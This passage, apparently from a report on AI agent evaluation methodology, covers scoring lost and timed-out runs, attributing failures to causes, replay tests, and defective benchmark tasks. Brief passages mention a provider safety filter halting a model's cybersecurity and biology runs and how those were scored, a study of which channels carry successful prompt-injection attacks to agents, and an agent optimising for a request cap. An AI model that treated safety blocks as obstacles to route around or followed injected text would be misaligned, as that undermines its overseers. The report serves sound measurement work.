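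In Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues separate failures by cause instead. They replace a run if the cloud job disappears, the container image fails to build, or the model's API keeps failing after the usual retries. Wrong output, excessive memory use, text beyond the model's length limit and timeouts all count as the agent's failures. This is fairer to the agent when runs are long, but someone has to identify the cause of each failure, and the categories can overlap. For instance, an agent that sends very long or frequent requests may hit API limits more often.

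Neither approach settles how to score a run that the provider deliberately stops. On three Accelerate Bench tasks, the provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 after flagging the sessions as cybersecurity or biology content. The evaluators scored those runs as zero, which gave the model 59.4% overall, compared with 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Its harness, Claude Code, normally passes flagged requests to another Claude model, but the evaluators' gateway sent every request to the model under test, so the fallback could not work. Substituting Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on the three tasks would have raised the overall score to 65.2%.

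A score of zero is reasonable if the aim is to measure this model alone in this setup. A customer who uses the fallback should expect a score closer to 65%. According to Liu and colleagues, other evaluators also differ on this. Vals AI has published one benchmark result both with the fallback and with the affected tasks counted as failures, while Artificial Analysis treats a run completed by a fallback model like any other.

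### Agent timeouts

Timeouts usually matter more than infrastructure failures because timeouts are more common. On SkillsBench, Zeng and colleagues recorded 520 timeouts and 45 infrastructure failures. They scored the timeouts as failures.

Timeouts may also be more common in one of the compared systems than in another. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based simulation, Zeng and colleagues counted a run as a timeout when it reached the step limit. Timeouts occurred in 660 of 2,412 runs without the reusable instructions and in 335 of 2,412 with their new method. Excluding them would remove 27% of the runs in the first group and 14% in the second, along with much of the evidence that the new method helps agents finish.

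A timeout should normally stay in the denominator, but it shouldn't automatically score zero. Buchanan et al. graded timed-out runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found that 11.8% passed. If the same share applied to the 14 timeouts in the example, one or two would become passes, and the all-planned rate would rise by less than a point. The effect would be larger for a system with many timeouts. Liu et al. and Gao et al. both run the verifier after a timeout and use its result.

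An agent that finishes the work but keeps running until it times out has arguably not completed the task, since a user would still be waiting for it. This is a reason to record the timeout separately from the grade, so that readers can count the run as a pass if they want to know whether the result was correct, or as a failure if they want to know whether it arrived on time.

A slow model server is a better reason to exclude a timeout. The evaluator should have evidence of the slowdown, such as response times far above normal in the server logs, and should set the response-time threshold before looking at any grades. The same rule should apply to runs that passed despite a slow server, because otherwise the evaluator would remove only failures.

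Another option is to limit something that a slow server cannot use up, such as the number of requests an agent makes to its model. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, allowed an agent controlling a simulated robot arm 14 requests per task. But this kind of limit rewards agents for packing more into each request, while a time limit would reward a different kind of saving. Yang and Xu let the agent's instructions improve over several rounds, and the improved versions used 14% to 26% fewer requests while making at least as many calls to the robot. They concluded that the agent had mainly learned to use fewer requests and had learned less about the robot's body.

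### Out-of-memory kills

When a program needs more memory than its container allows, the operating system kills it. Liu and colleagues scored these kills as agent failures, except for one that had no verifier result. They have a strong case for counting them as failures, because all agents work under the same memory limit on a given task, and staying within the available resources is part of optimising a program.

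On other benchmarks the limit itself can be wrong. In their audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues found tasks on which the benchmark's own reference solution or tests reached the memory or disk limit. If a correct solution barely fits, a kill may reveal little about the agent, and the evaluator should treat it as a possible task defect. The repaired version allows at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and tests need. (How much extra memory raises scores is a separate matter, which needs an experiment.)

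The host machine can also run short of memory because too many containers share it. A container may then be killed even though it hasn't reached its own memory limit. This is an infrastructure error, so the run should be repeated.

The decision also depends on what the operating system killed. If it killed only a command that the agent had started, the agent can read the error, try a method that needs less memory, and still pass, so the run should always count. If the kill stopped the whole container, the agent had no chance to recover. The evaluator should then check the container's peak memory, its limit, and the memory that the reference solution needs. Exceeding a limit that left comfortable room for the reference solution suggests an agent failure, though the harness may be partly responsible if its own processes used much of the memory.

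### When the lost runs are not a random sample

The scored-only rate is reliable when breakdowns happen at random, but often they don't. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 in four harnesses on 200 tasks built from recordings of people working in a terminal, and reported both pass rates. The possible ranges in the table follow from the paper's counts.

| Harness | Passed | Failed | Lost | All-planned | Scored-only | Possible range |
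|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 125 | 68 | 7 | 62.5% | 64.8% | 62.5–66.0% |
| Claude Code | 116 | 75 | 9 | 58.0% | 60.7% | 58.0–62.5% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 104 | 70 | 26 | 52.0% | 59.8% | 52.0–65.0% |
| OpenHands | 90 | 67 | 43 | 45.0% | 57.3% | 45.0–66.5% |

OpenHands trails Terminus-2 by 17.5 points on the all-planned rate and by 7.5 on the scored-only rate. The possible ranges overlap, so the counts alone do not prove that Terminus-2 would have won if no runs had been lost, but OpenHands would have needed an unlikely number of passes to overtake it.

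Most of the extra losses come from failed installations. Terminus-2 needs only a working shell in the container, but the other harnesses have to be installed there first. Installation fails on about 10% of TerminalWorld's tasks because they use old versions of Linux whose software repositories have closed. The harnesses therefore attempted different sets of tasks. The scored-only rate overstates OpenHands's performance if the tasks on old systems are harder than average, and understates it if they are easier.

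Comparing the systems only on tasks that all of them completed removes this mismatch. Chu and colleagues did this when they compared eight models by task type, using the 179 tasks that had no errors for any model. But the shared set shrinks as more systems are compared, and here it would leave out many of the old Linux versions. Someone who maintains old servers might reasonably prefer the all-planned rate, since they can't use a harness that won't install.

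Terminus-2 lost some runs too, partly because its adapter sometimes sent keystrokes before the terminal session was ready. Chu and colleagues group this with the other evaluation errors. Under the definitions used here, it is a workflow error because the fault is in the harness. Excluding the affected runs makes sense when comparing models, but they should count against Terminus-2 when comparing harnesses.

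Losses can also fall almost entirely on a few systems. In one control experiment, Lin and colleagues scored 1,786 of 1,980 planned runs, or 90% overall. Six of the ten configurations lost no runs, but the two Qwen configurations each had complete results for only 1 of the 33 base tasks, because a base task counted as complete only if all six of its runs were scored. They reported coverage for Qwen but left out the accuracy estimates. Coverage should always be reported separately for each system, because the overall figure can hide losses like these.

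Long tasks are especially likely to be missing from the scored results. If a run has a 5% chance of breaking in each hour, a one-hour run has a 95% chance of completing and an eight-hour run has a 66% chance. If a benchmark has equal numbers of one-hour and eight-hour tasks, and the agent passes 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones, its true pass rate is 60%. The pass rate among scored runs alone would be about 64%, because more of the long tasks are missing. Repeating each broken run until it completes would restore the equal mix of tasks and give 60%.

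Repeating broken runs does not help if failing attempts at a given task take longer than successful ones. This seems to be common. On TerminalWorld, Chu and colleagues found that failed attempts took about 1.4 times as long as successful ones. Breakdowns that occur at a constant hourly rate would then remove a disproportionate number of failures, and each replacement would have a new chance of passing. The best remedy is to reduce breakdowns. If that is impossible, the evaluator can at least compare how long the broken and completed runs lasted.

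### Reruns that depend on the result

Evaluators can also bias scores by treating failures differently from passes. If an agent passes half the time, repeating every failure once and keeping any pass raises its score from 50% to 75%. Few evaluators would do this openly, but they can easily introduce a milder bias by accident because they have more reason to investigate failures than passes.

In the 200-run example, suppose that 20 of the scored runs logged a brief network warning that did not affect the outcome. Ten of these runs passed and 10 failed. The evaluator checks only the failures, blames the network for the 10 with warnings and repeats them. Five now pass, which raises the all-planned rate from 52.0% to 54.5%, although the agent is no better. Repeating all 20 would leave the expected score unchanged, since about as many passes would turn into failures as failures into passes.

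Regrading carries the same risk. Liu and colleagues took 173 finished programs and had the same verifier judge each one twice more. The two new verdicts differed for 10 of them. In seven cases, the program's numerical output was within the permitted error in only one of the two judgments, and in the other three, the program failed to run in one of them. An evaluator who regraded only the failures would find only the changes that favour the agent.

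Evaluators can avoid choosing runs by their scores if they decide which runs count before seeing any grades. In the current version of Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues fix the replacement for a broken run in advance and use its result whatever it is. In the earlier version, when an agent had more than three valid runs on a task, they used the three most recent. This choice depended only on completion time and run status, but someone could still have abused the rule by starting another run after a bad score to push the oldest result out of the set. Liu and colleagues say they scheduled replacements according to coverage and API availability, which would prevent this.

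A written rerun policy needs to specify which logged events trigger a rerun, how many reruns are allowed, which result counts, and what happens if every attempt breaks. Ideally, a script applies the policy without access to the grades. Without a limit, reruns could continue indefinitely, and a task that breaks ten times in a row may itself be faulty. If the last permitted attempt also breaks, the run should be recorded as lost and counted against coverage.

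### Leaving out whole tasks

Some tasks are broken for every system. O'Connor sampled 32 tasks from SWE-bench Lite but evaluated only 31, because the container for the other failed to build for every model. Liu and colleagues removed three candidate tasks whose verifiers gave every program zero. Removing these tasks could not favour one system over another in the same study. An evaluator who removed a task because one particular system kept breaking on it could favour that system.

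Removing problems, even for a good reason, makes results harder to compare across studies. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6% on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. It omitted the other 23 because their solutions could not run on its infrastructure, and noted that counting them as failures would give 52.1%. If the model had solved all 23, its score would have been 56.7%. Comparisons with a model tested on all 500 problems therefore had an uncertainty of almost five points, in addition to any effect of different harnesses.

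## Assigning a cause from the transcript

After deciding which runs count, an evaluator has to work out why the failed ones failed. The surest way is to change the suspected cause and run the task again, but that is expensive, so most evaluators judge the cause from the run's records. This can work well if the records are complete and the labelling rules are clear. Without clear rules, the percentage of failures assigned to each cause may mostly reflect the order in which the evaluator checked for causes.

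### From the logs to a label

The reader needs four records of each failed run:

- the transcript, with the exact prompts and the model's raw replies;
- the harness log, with retries, parsing errors, shortened text and the reason for stopping;
- the container's events, such as failed installations, restarts and memory kills;
- the grader's full output, including which checks failed.

Shared timestamps make these records much more useful because the reader can see, for example, whether an empty reply arrived in the same second as a server error.

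The first step is to rule out infrastructure errors, and a script can do much of this. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a scanner that searches tool outputs for "command not found" errors and lists each missing program with the message where it appears. Each match still has to be checked, because the agent may have guessed at a program it was never told was available, or recovered in the next step. The reader should also check the grader's verdict at this point. If the grader marked correct work as wrong, there is no faulty step to find, and the task itself needs an audit.

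Next, the reader looks for the first step whose output was wrong given its input. The input matters because later steps can repeat an earlier error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. Several steps contain the wrong town, but only the misreading was wrong given its input. If the program had returned Quincy, the agent would have read it correctly and the error would have come from an earlier step.

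Agents also make small mistakes and correct them, so the first mistake in a transcript is often not the cause of the failure. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to look for the first *major* error, the one that made the answer fail. The model is also given correct answers that other models gave to the same question. A human reader can similarly compare the failed run with a passing run of the same task, though two runs can differ without either being wrong.

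Some failures have no obvious wrong step. An agent that tries nearly the same fix twenty times may do something reasonable each time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) searches for such loops separately and looks for the step that started or sustained the repetition. Without this search, the method's accuracy at finding the decisive step fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on one set of logs.

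The evidence may also be too thin to show where a fault began. Li and colleagues told their annotators to code the stage where the fault entered if the evidence showed it, and otherwise the stage where it first became visible. This keeps labels consistent, but it shifts blame towards later stages when the logs are poor. Whoever reads the transcript should therefore note which part of the rule they applied.

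The reader chooses the label by checking what the model had received at the faulty step. In the birthplace example, the misreading is a model error if the agent had the program's full output in its prompt, and a workflow error if the harness had cut the output short. Recording the step number and a supporting quotation lets someone else check the label in a minute or two. A second reader should label a random sample of the failures without seeing the first reader's labels.

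On a large benchmark, a model usually has to do the first reading of the transcripts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends using models this way to find measurement problems in long runs. It refers evaluators to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute that describes how to prepare the logs, design a scanner, and repeatedly validate and improve it. In practice, this means comparing the scanner's labels with those of people who have read the same transcripts, and changing its instructions where its labels are wrong.

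The choice of judge model can also affect the results, as *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) found when it tried three models in one scanner. It then used a single judge for all the systems under test, to keep the measurements on one scale. That makes comparisons fairer, but the judge may still misread one system's transcripts more often than another's.

### A fixed order of blame

Many failed runs contain more than one fault, so an evaluator who gives each failure a single label needs a rule for choosing among the faults. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) implements its rule as code.

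In the benchmark, a coding agent called the *builder* reads a company's documents, staff chats and software documentation and writes a customer-support agent. The support agent then handles tickets from simulated customers, using only what the builder included in it. In two of the benchmark's three environments, the company's policies change over six stages, and the builder has to update the agent each time.

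The benchmark has 668 tickets across three environments. Redwood Inference, a fictional AI hosting company, has 290 tickets and a document collection that grows from 26 to 79. Skyway Air, a fictional airline, has 311 tickets and more than 10,000 documents, few of which contain rules that the agent needs. The third environment has 67 tickets and five versions of the same documents, including one with missing clauses and one with contradictory drafts. On Skyway Air, six builders each made six prescribed designs, for 36 runs. Seven runs in each of the other two environments bring the total to 50 runs and 15,571 conversations. Every support agent and simulated customer ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a difference in pass rate comes from what the builder made or from chance. Chance is a real possibility because Devanathan and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

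Code checks the final state of the ticketing system and the agent's actions to decide whether a ticket passes. For example, the agent must have assigned the right team and paid the right refund without changing anything else. For each failed check, more code goes through the following list in order and stops at the first condition that applies.

| Order | Condition | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
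| 1 | Sandbox timeout, grader error or provider outage | Nobody; the evaluators grade the ticket again |
| 2 | The support agent does not start, or exceeds the limit on prompt size | Builder |
| 3 | A rule that the check depends on is missing from the support agent | Builder |
| 4 | The rules are present, but the agent never obtained a decisive detail from the customer | Agent |
| 5 | The rules are present, but the agent crashed or timed out | Agent |
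| 6 | The rules and the customer's details were available, and the outcome was still wrong | Agent |

A judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reads the support agent's files to check whether a rule is present, and the conversation to check whether the agent got the details it needed. Because models sometimes report text that does not exist, the judge has to copy out a passage that states the rule. A script then searches the files for an exact match, ignoring spacing and capitalization. If it finds none, the rule counts as missing.

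This check takes little effort and catches invented quotations. It doesn't detect when the judge overlooks a rule that is there, in which case the builder is wrongly blamed. A genuine quotation may also leave out part of the rule.

In all three environments, most failed checks occurred even though the support agent had the rule it needed. In the two environments with few documents, the agent usually failed by choosing the wrong outcome. It guessed a value, closed the ticket early or handed it to a person when it should have asked a question. On Skyway Air, missing rules, missing customer details and mistakes in execution each caused roughly a third of the failures. Four in ten Skyway tickets failed even when every rule was present.

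The order in which causes were checked biases the results against this finding, which makes it more convincing. If a rule was missing and the agent also handled the conversation badly, the builder was blamed, so checking the agent first could only have raised the agent's share.

However, an agent failure in this scheme is often not a model error. The builder also wrote the support agent's prompts, tools and control logic, but the scheme blames it only for missing rules and for breaking the build specification. On Skyway tickets where the rule was present, the same model made a mistake on about one in four when the builder had sorted the policies into separate prompts, and on about four in ten when the agent had to search the raw documents. Outdated rules also lowered the pass rate. Among tickets with every needed rule present, it fell from about seven in ten to one in three once the agent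 held six or more old versions.

In another example, about nine in ten agents paid customers who did not qualify but politely asked for an exception. Most of the agents that refused had a checklist, written by the builder, to complete before paying. By the definitions used here, many of these failures have a workflow fault as well as a model fault. The results are good evidence that finding the rules is not the main difficulty, but they do not show that the model is the main cause of the failures.

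### What the order does to the shares

Suppose an evaluator examines 100 failures. The workflow alone caused 20 of them, the model alone caused 50, and both contributed to the other 30.

| Reporting rule | Workflow | Both | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the workflow first | 50 | – | 50 |
| Blame the model first | 20 | – | 80 |
| Report the overlap | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The workflow can look like half of the problem or a fifth of it for the same set of failures, depending on which cause is checked first. Either order can be reasonable. A developer who can change only the workflow has good reason to check it first.

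This causes trouble when evaluators compare systems. A second system might have 20 workflow-only failures, 75 model-only failures and 5 with both faults. If the evaluator blames the model first, both systems have 20 workflow failures and 80 model failures, so they look identical. If the evaluator blames the workflow first, the original system has 50 of each, while the new one has 25 workflow failures and 75 model failures.

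Evaluators should therefore publish the overlap as its own category. This requires the transcript reader to keep checking after finding one fault, at least on a random sample. The judge in Context2Agent Bench already checks rules and customer details separately, so counting the failures that lack both should take little extra work.

The overlap does not show how many failures a repair would remove. If either fault alone was enough to cause the 30 shared failures, repairing the workflow would fix only the 20 workflow-only failures. If the shared failures needed both faults, the same repair would fix all 50. The reader usually cannot tell which is true without rerunning the task.

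### Agreement between readers

Li and colleagues had a second annotator label a sample of failures as agentic, non-agentic or mixed without seeing the earlier labels. The two annotators' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.71 on 150 failures from GitHub and 0.79 on 80 from research papers.

Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two readers would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each reader assigned labels at random in that reader's usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two readers each call 80% of failures model errors and 20% workflow errors, they would agree by chance on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is $(0.84 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.5$, only halfway between chance and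 perfect agreement.

In Li and colleagues' full GitHub set, the agentic and non-agentic shares were nearly equal. If both annotators used the labels in about those proportions, chance agreement was about 49%, and a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on roughly 85% of the failures. They disagreed about the cause of around one failure in seven. That is decent agreement for this kind of work, but a difference of two or three percentage points between breakdowns by different annotators means little.

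Agreement in the pilot rounds was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the annotators interpreted boundary cases and detailed categories differently. Li and colleagues then rewrote the codebook, boundary rules and evidence-extraction templates, and froze them before the main coding. Detailed labels remained harder to agree on, with a kappa of 0.65 for the exact type of GitHub failure. Evaluators using a new set of categories should expect low agreement at first and plan for a pilot.

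Two readers can agree and both be wrong, especially if they use the same codebook and the same incomplete log. In the Ollama case, the harness replaced a server error with an ordinary-looking reply, so both readers would probably blame the model.

Accurate labels can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a dataset of attacks on agents to study which channels deliver successful attacks. A language model confirmed the labels in all 50 cases it checked, although it could see the original labels. Responses from outside services delivered the attack in 84.6% of the labelled task pairs and carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. The second figure therefore mostly reflects how the dataset was built, and doesn't show that this channel is the most dangerous. Failure breakdowns can mislead in the same way. If most tasks in a benchmark need a web search, most failures will involve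 one too, whether or not search is a weakness. Comparing the failure rates of tasks with and without a search is more informative, provided the tasks are otherwise similar.

Automatic labelling needs the same scrutiny. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used a language model to sort about 7,000 wrong answers, from 83 models on 35 datasets, into 17 categories. They report that the categories covered 95.2% of the errors. To test accuracy, they showed a second model errors, each with its assigned label and another chosen at random, and it chose the assigned label 92% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and many random alternatives are easy to reject, such as "refusal" for a mistake in converting units. A high score therefore shows that the labels are sensible descriptions, but not that they identify the cause.

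Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared their results for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with a manual analysis, and found similar proportions. This is better evidence because people assigned the labels in the manual analysis, although the totals can be similar even when the labels for individual answers differ. The categories describe almost entirely what the model did, so an answer that the server cut short could be labelled "missing required element", and a later reader would take it for a model error.

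### How well models find the faulty step

Most research on automatic attribution uses Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

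Results have improved a lot since then. EMFA, a method from Liao and colleagues, traces how errors spread through a run before choosing a step. BLADE, from Guo and colleagues, checks whether each agent used its information correctly. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models. The table gives the results on the benchmark's two parts, which are 58 mostly long logs from one hand-built system and 126 shorter logs from automatically generated systems.

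| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE (Guo and colleagues) | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt only (Zheng and colleagues) | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompt only (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

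Even the best of these methods misses the exact step in about six out of ten long logs and nearly half of the short ones. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 long logs. If so, 39.3% is 11 correct answers, and one more would add 3.6 points.

Some models' internal activations may contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of several small open models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. But part of the gap may exist because the classifier, unlike the prompted model, was trained on labelled failures.

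Accuracy is much higher on artificial failures than on natural ones. *Who&When Pro*, a successor from 2026, has 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Each one replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts a single fault. On runs from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, BLADE found the inserted step 80.9% of the time, but it found the right step in only 31.0% of the same system's natural failures. Real failures may contain several mistakes. Run length also has an effect, as BLADE's accuracy was 56.1% on the artificial Magentic-One runs with more than seven agent steps.

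Guo and colleagues also found that the artificial logs could reveal the inserted fault. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, the inserted step was the only one whose text differed from a separate record of instructions, so they removed that record before testing. Evaluators who plant faults to test their own judge should check for similar leaks and not expect the judge to do as well on real failures.

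When Guo and colleagues gave their model a map of which steps relied on which earlier ones, accuracy rose on some sets of logs and fell on another. Adding checks of whether each agent had used its sources correctly then raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points. On three sets of logs, checking only 13% to 23% of the possible handoffs worked at least as well as checking them all. A person reading a transcript can therefore work back from the wrong answer through the steps it relied on, without comparing every pair of messages. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes another approach, AgentRx, in which a model writes down conditions that a correct run should meet. The software then checks each step against them and passes the results to a judge, which has less raw text to sort through.

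A good score on Who&When is only indirect evidence that a model can distinguish model, workflow and infrastructure errors. The benchmark tests whether it can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Finding the right step does not show whether the agent's model or its prompt was at fault, and a server outage may not appear in the transcript.

For a breakdown of errors by cause, accurate totals matter more than getting every label right. Zhang and colleagues found that totals were more reliable than individual labels. Mistakes cancel out if they are equally common in each direction, but a judge may favor one cause. Suppose a judge labels 90% of model errors correctly but also labels 40% of workflow errors as model errors. If the true split is 50/50, the judge will report 65% model errors.

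The evaluator can correct for this if the judge's error rates are known. Let $r$ be the reported share of model errors, $a$ the share of true model errors that get that label, and $b$ the share of workflow errors that wrongly get it. The true share is then

$$m = \frac{r-b}{a-b} = \frac{0.65-0.40}{0.90-0.40} = 0.50.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are close, a small error in either changes the answer a lot. To estimate them, the evaluator also needs a sample of failures whose causes they know with more confidence than they could get from reading the transcript.

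### Replaying the suspected step

Replay can supply that sample. The evaluator restores the run to just before the suspected fault, corrects the fault and lets the same agent finish. The evaluator does this several times with the correction and several times without it, then compares the pass rates.

Suppose the harness cut a test failure out of a long output. The evaluator puts the missing text back, and 12 of 20 continuations pass. With the shortened text, 3 of 20 pass. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the two pass rates, each from $n$ continuations, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

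$$p_1-p_0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

The difference here is 45 points, with an interval from about 18 to 72, so the missing text almost certainly contributed to the failure. With only five continuations of each kind, 3 passes against 1 would give a similar difference, 40 points, but the interval would extend below zero.

The correction should not include work the model was meant to do. Restoring text that the harness removed is a fair test of the workflow, but replacing the model's reply with the solution would make almost any run pass. To test for a model error, the evaluator can rerun the step several times with the same prompt. If the prompt contains everything the model needs and the model still makes the same mistake nearly every time, the case for a model error is strong. If the model usually gets the step right, the original mistake was still the model's, but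 an uncommon one.

Adding text to a prompt can also change what the model does, regardless of the text's content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore include a placebo (harmless text of the same length) in their list of possible edits. They describe a method called REFLECT, which inserts a repair message and compares its effect with that of a placebo message and that of a repair at the wrong step. If all three help equally, the repair itself probably didn't cause the improvement.

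Changing only the apparent source of a statement can also have a large effect. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, the same wrong claims appeared either as a model's own earlier reasoning or as text from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they seemed to come from one of the other sources. A model may therefore overlook a mistake partly because of where the harness put the text.

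If the fault has already changed the agent's files, correcting only the transcript will leave it inconsistent with them. The evaluator must also restore the files or restart from before the fault. ChainSWE, another benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, shows how much inherited files can matter. Its agents repair a series of bugs in one code repository. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each attempt started from a correct repository, but only 36.5% when it started from the repository as earlier repairs had left it. Someone reading only the last transcript could easily miss damage from those earlier repairs.

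The restored run also has to behave like the original, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp's saved environments did not always do. Their restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 test states, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The evaluator has to check an unedited restored copy against the original run, or against one rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions. Exact repetition may be impossible when a company hosts the model, and the evaluator then has to compare results over many continuations.

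In the last stage of EMFA, which Liao and colleagues call counterfactual verification, a model judges whether repairing a step would have saved the run. This can sound like replay, but nothing is rerun. *AgenTracer* uses real replays and planted faults to label failures, then trains a small model on them. The trained model still reads transcripts, however, and Liao and colleagues list its step accuracy on Who&When as 20.7% for the long logs and 37.3% for the short ones.

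Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in the agent's history should support the claim with an intervention. Intervening on every failure would be impractical on most benchmarks, but they also accept a labelling method validated on a representative set of replayed failures. An evaluator could therefore label every failure by reading its transcript, replay a random sample, and use the results to estimate the error rates $a$ and $b$. Failures with two faults or no clear cause are worth extra replays, but those results should stay out of the estimates because the added hard cases would make the labels look less accurate than they are.

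## Finding failures caused by the benchmark itself

An agent can have the right information and a working harness and server, write a correct solution, and still fail because the tests require something else. This looks like a model error in the transcript, since the agent finished its work and its solution failed the tests. Unless someone also checks the tasks, such failures will be counted as model errors in the breakdown.

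### Why defects matter more near the top score

Suppose 6 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark have tests that reject every correct solution. As systems get better at the other 94, those 6 make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

| Share of sound tasks solved | Failures on sound tasks | Failures on defective tasks | Defective share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 6 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.4 | 6 | 39% |
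| 99% | 0.9 | 6 | 86% |

If a share $d$ of the tasks is defective and a system solves a share $s$ of the sound ones, defects account for

$$\frac{d}{d+(1-d)(1-s)}$$

of its failures. This assumes that nobody ever passes a defective task, which is too strict for real benchmarks, but the trend is the same if some systems do.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of failures caused by a benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. One problem asked for type hints in diagrams, but its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`,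 which was not in the description, so a correct solution that used another name failed on import. Another problem's tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more flawed problems among those OpenAI didn't audit. Three experts reviewed each problem before SWE-bench Verified came out, so careful screening did not prevent these flaws.

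Some benchmark defects appear only when agents are good enough to reach them. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks involve reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data. They found 15 task errors, including wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks, that weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter. They also used agents' logs to narrow a second set of tasks, from other fields, to 24, then removed five more after reading the failures from 12 further runs.

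Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI once estimated how much of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, was out of reach for current models. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, allowed for 10% to be cautious, and concluded that another 20% were probably beyond the models. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some of these errors may not have affected any model's score, so 42% cannot simply replace 10% in the old calculation. But the 20% estimate depended on an error allowance that was probably much too low.

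Faulty tasks also limit the level of reliability a benchmark can measure. METR (2026), which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, explains that estimating performance at 99% reliability requires far fewer than 1% of tasks to be faulty. If 2% were faulty, scores could stop rising at 98%, and every model would appear to fall short of 99% even on the shortest tasks.

### The Terminal-Bench 2.1 audit

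People and models had also reviewed Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release, but within months its public issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of task defects. Buchanan and colleagues audited it with a team of agents. One agent collected the task files, old transcripts and public complaints. Another classified each defect and drafted a repair. A third ran the reference solution and checked the diagnosis for mistakes. Human maintainers then decided what to change.

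Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Some tasks had more than one type of defect, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Defect | Tasks | Share of the 28 |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the tests disagree | 16 | 57% |
| An outside dependency, such as a package or website, has changed | 12 | 43% |
| The environment or its resource limits prevent a valid solution from running reliably | 8 | 29% |

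The environment faults are task defects under this report's definitions, because the benchmark specifies the container and its limits. An operator who follows the rules exactly will still get the failure. The compile-compcert task described earlier was one of the eight.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 systems on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and rankings by up to three places. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests that the broad order is stable, but a few swaps between neighbours barely lower the correlation when systems range from weak to very strong. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose three places, and its gain was over 7 points larger than the general trend predicted. The two weakest systems lost accuracy. Of the repaired tasks, 19 were rated hard, so making them solvable did little for systems that rarely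 solve hard tasks.

Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The largest change was on polyglot-c-py, where the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Agents had often been writing valid solutions that the old tests rejected.

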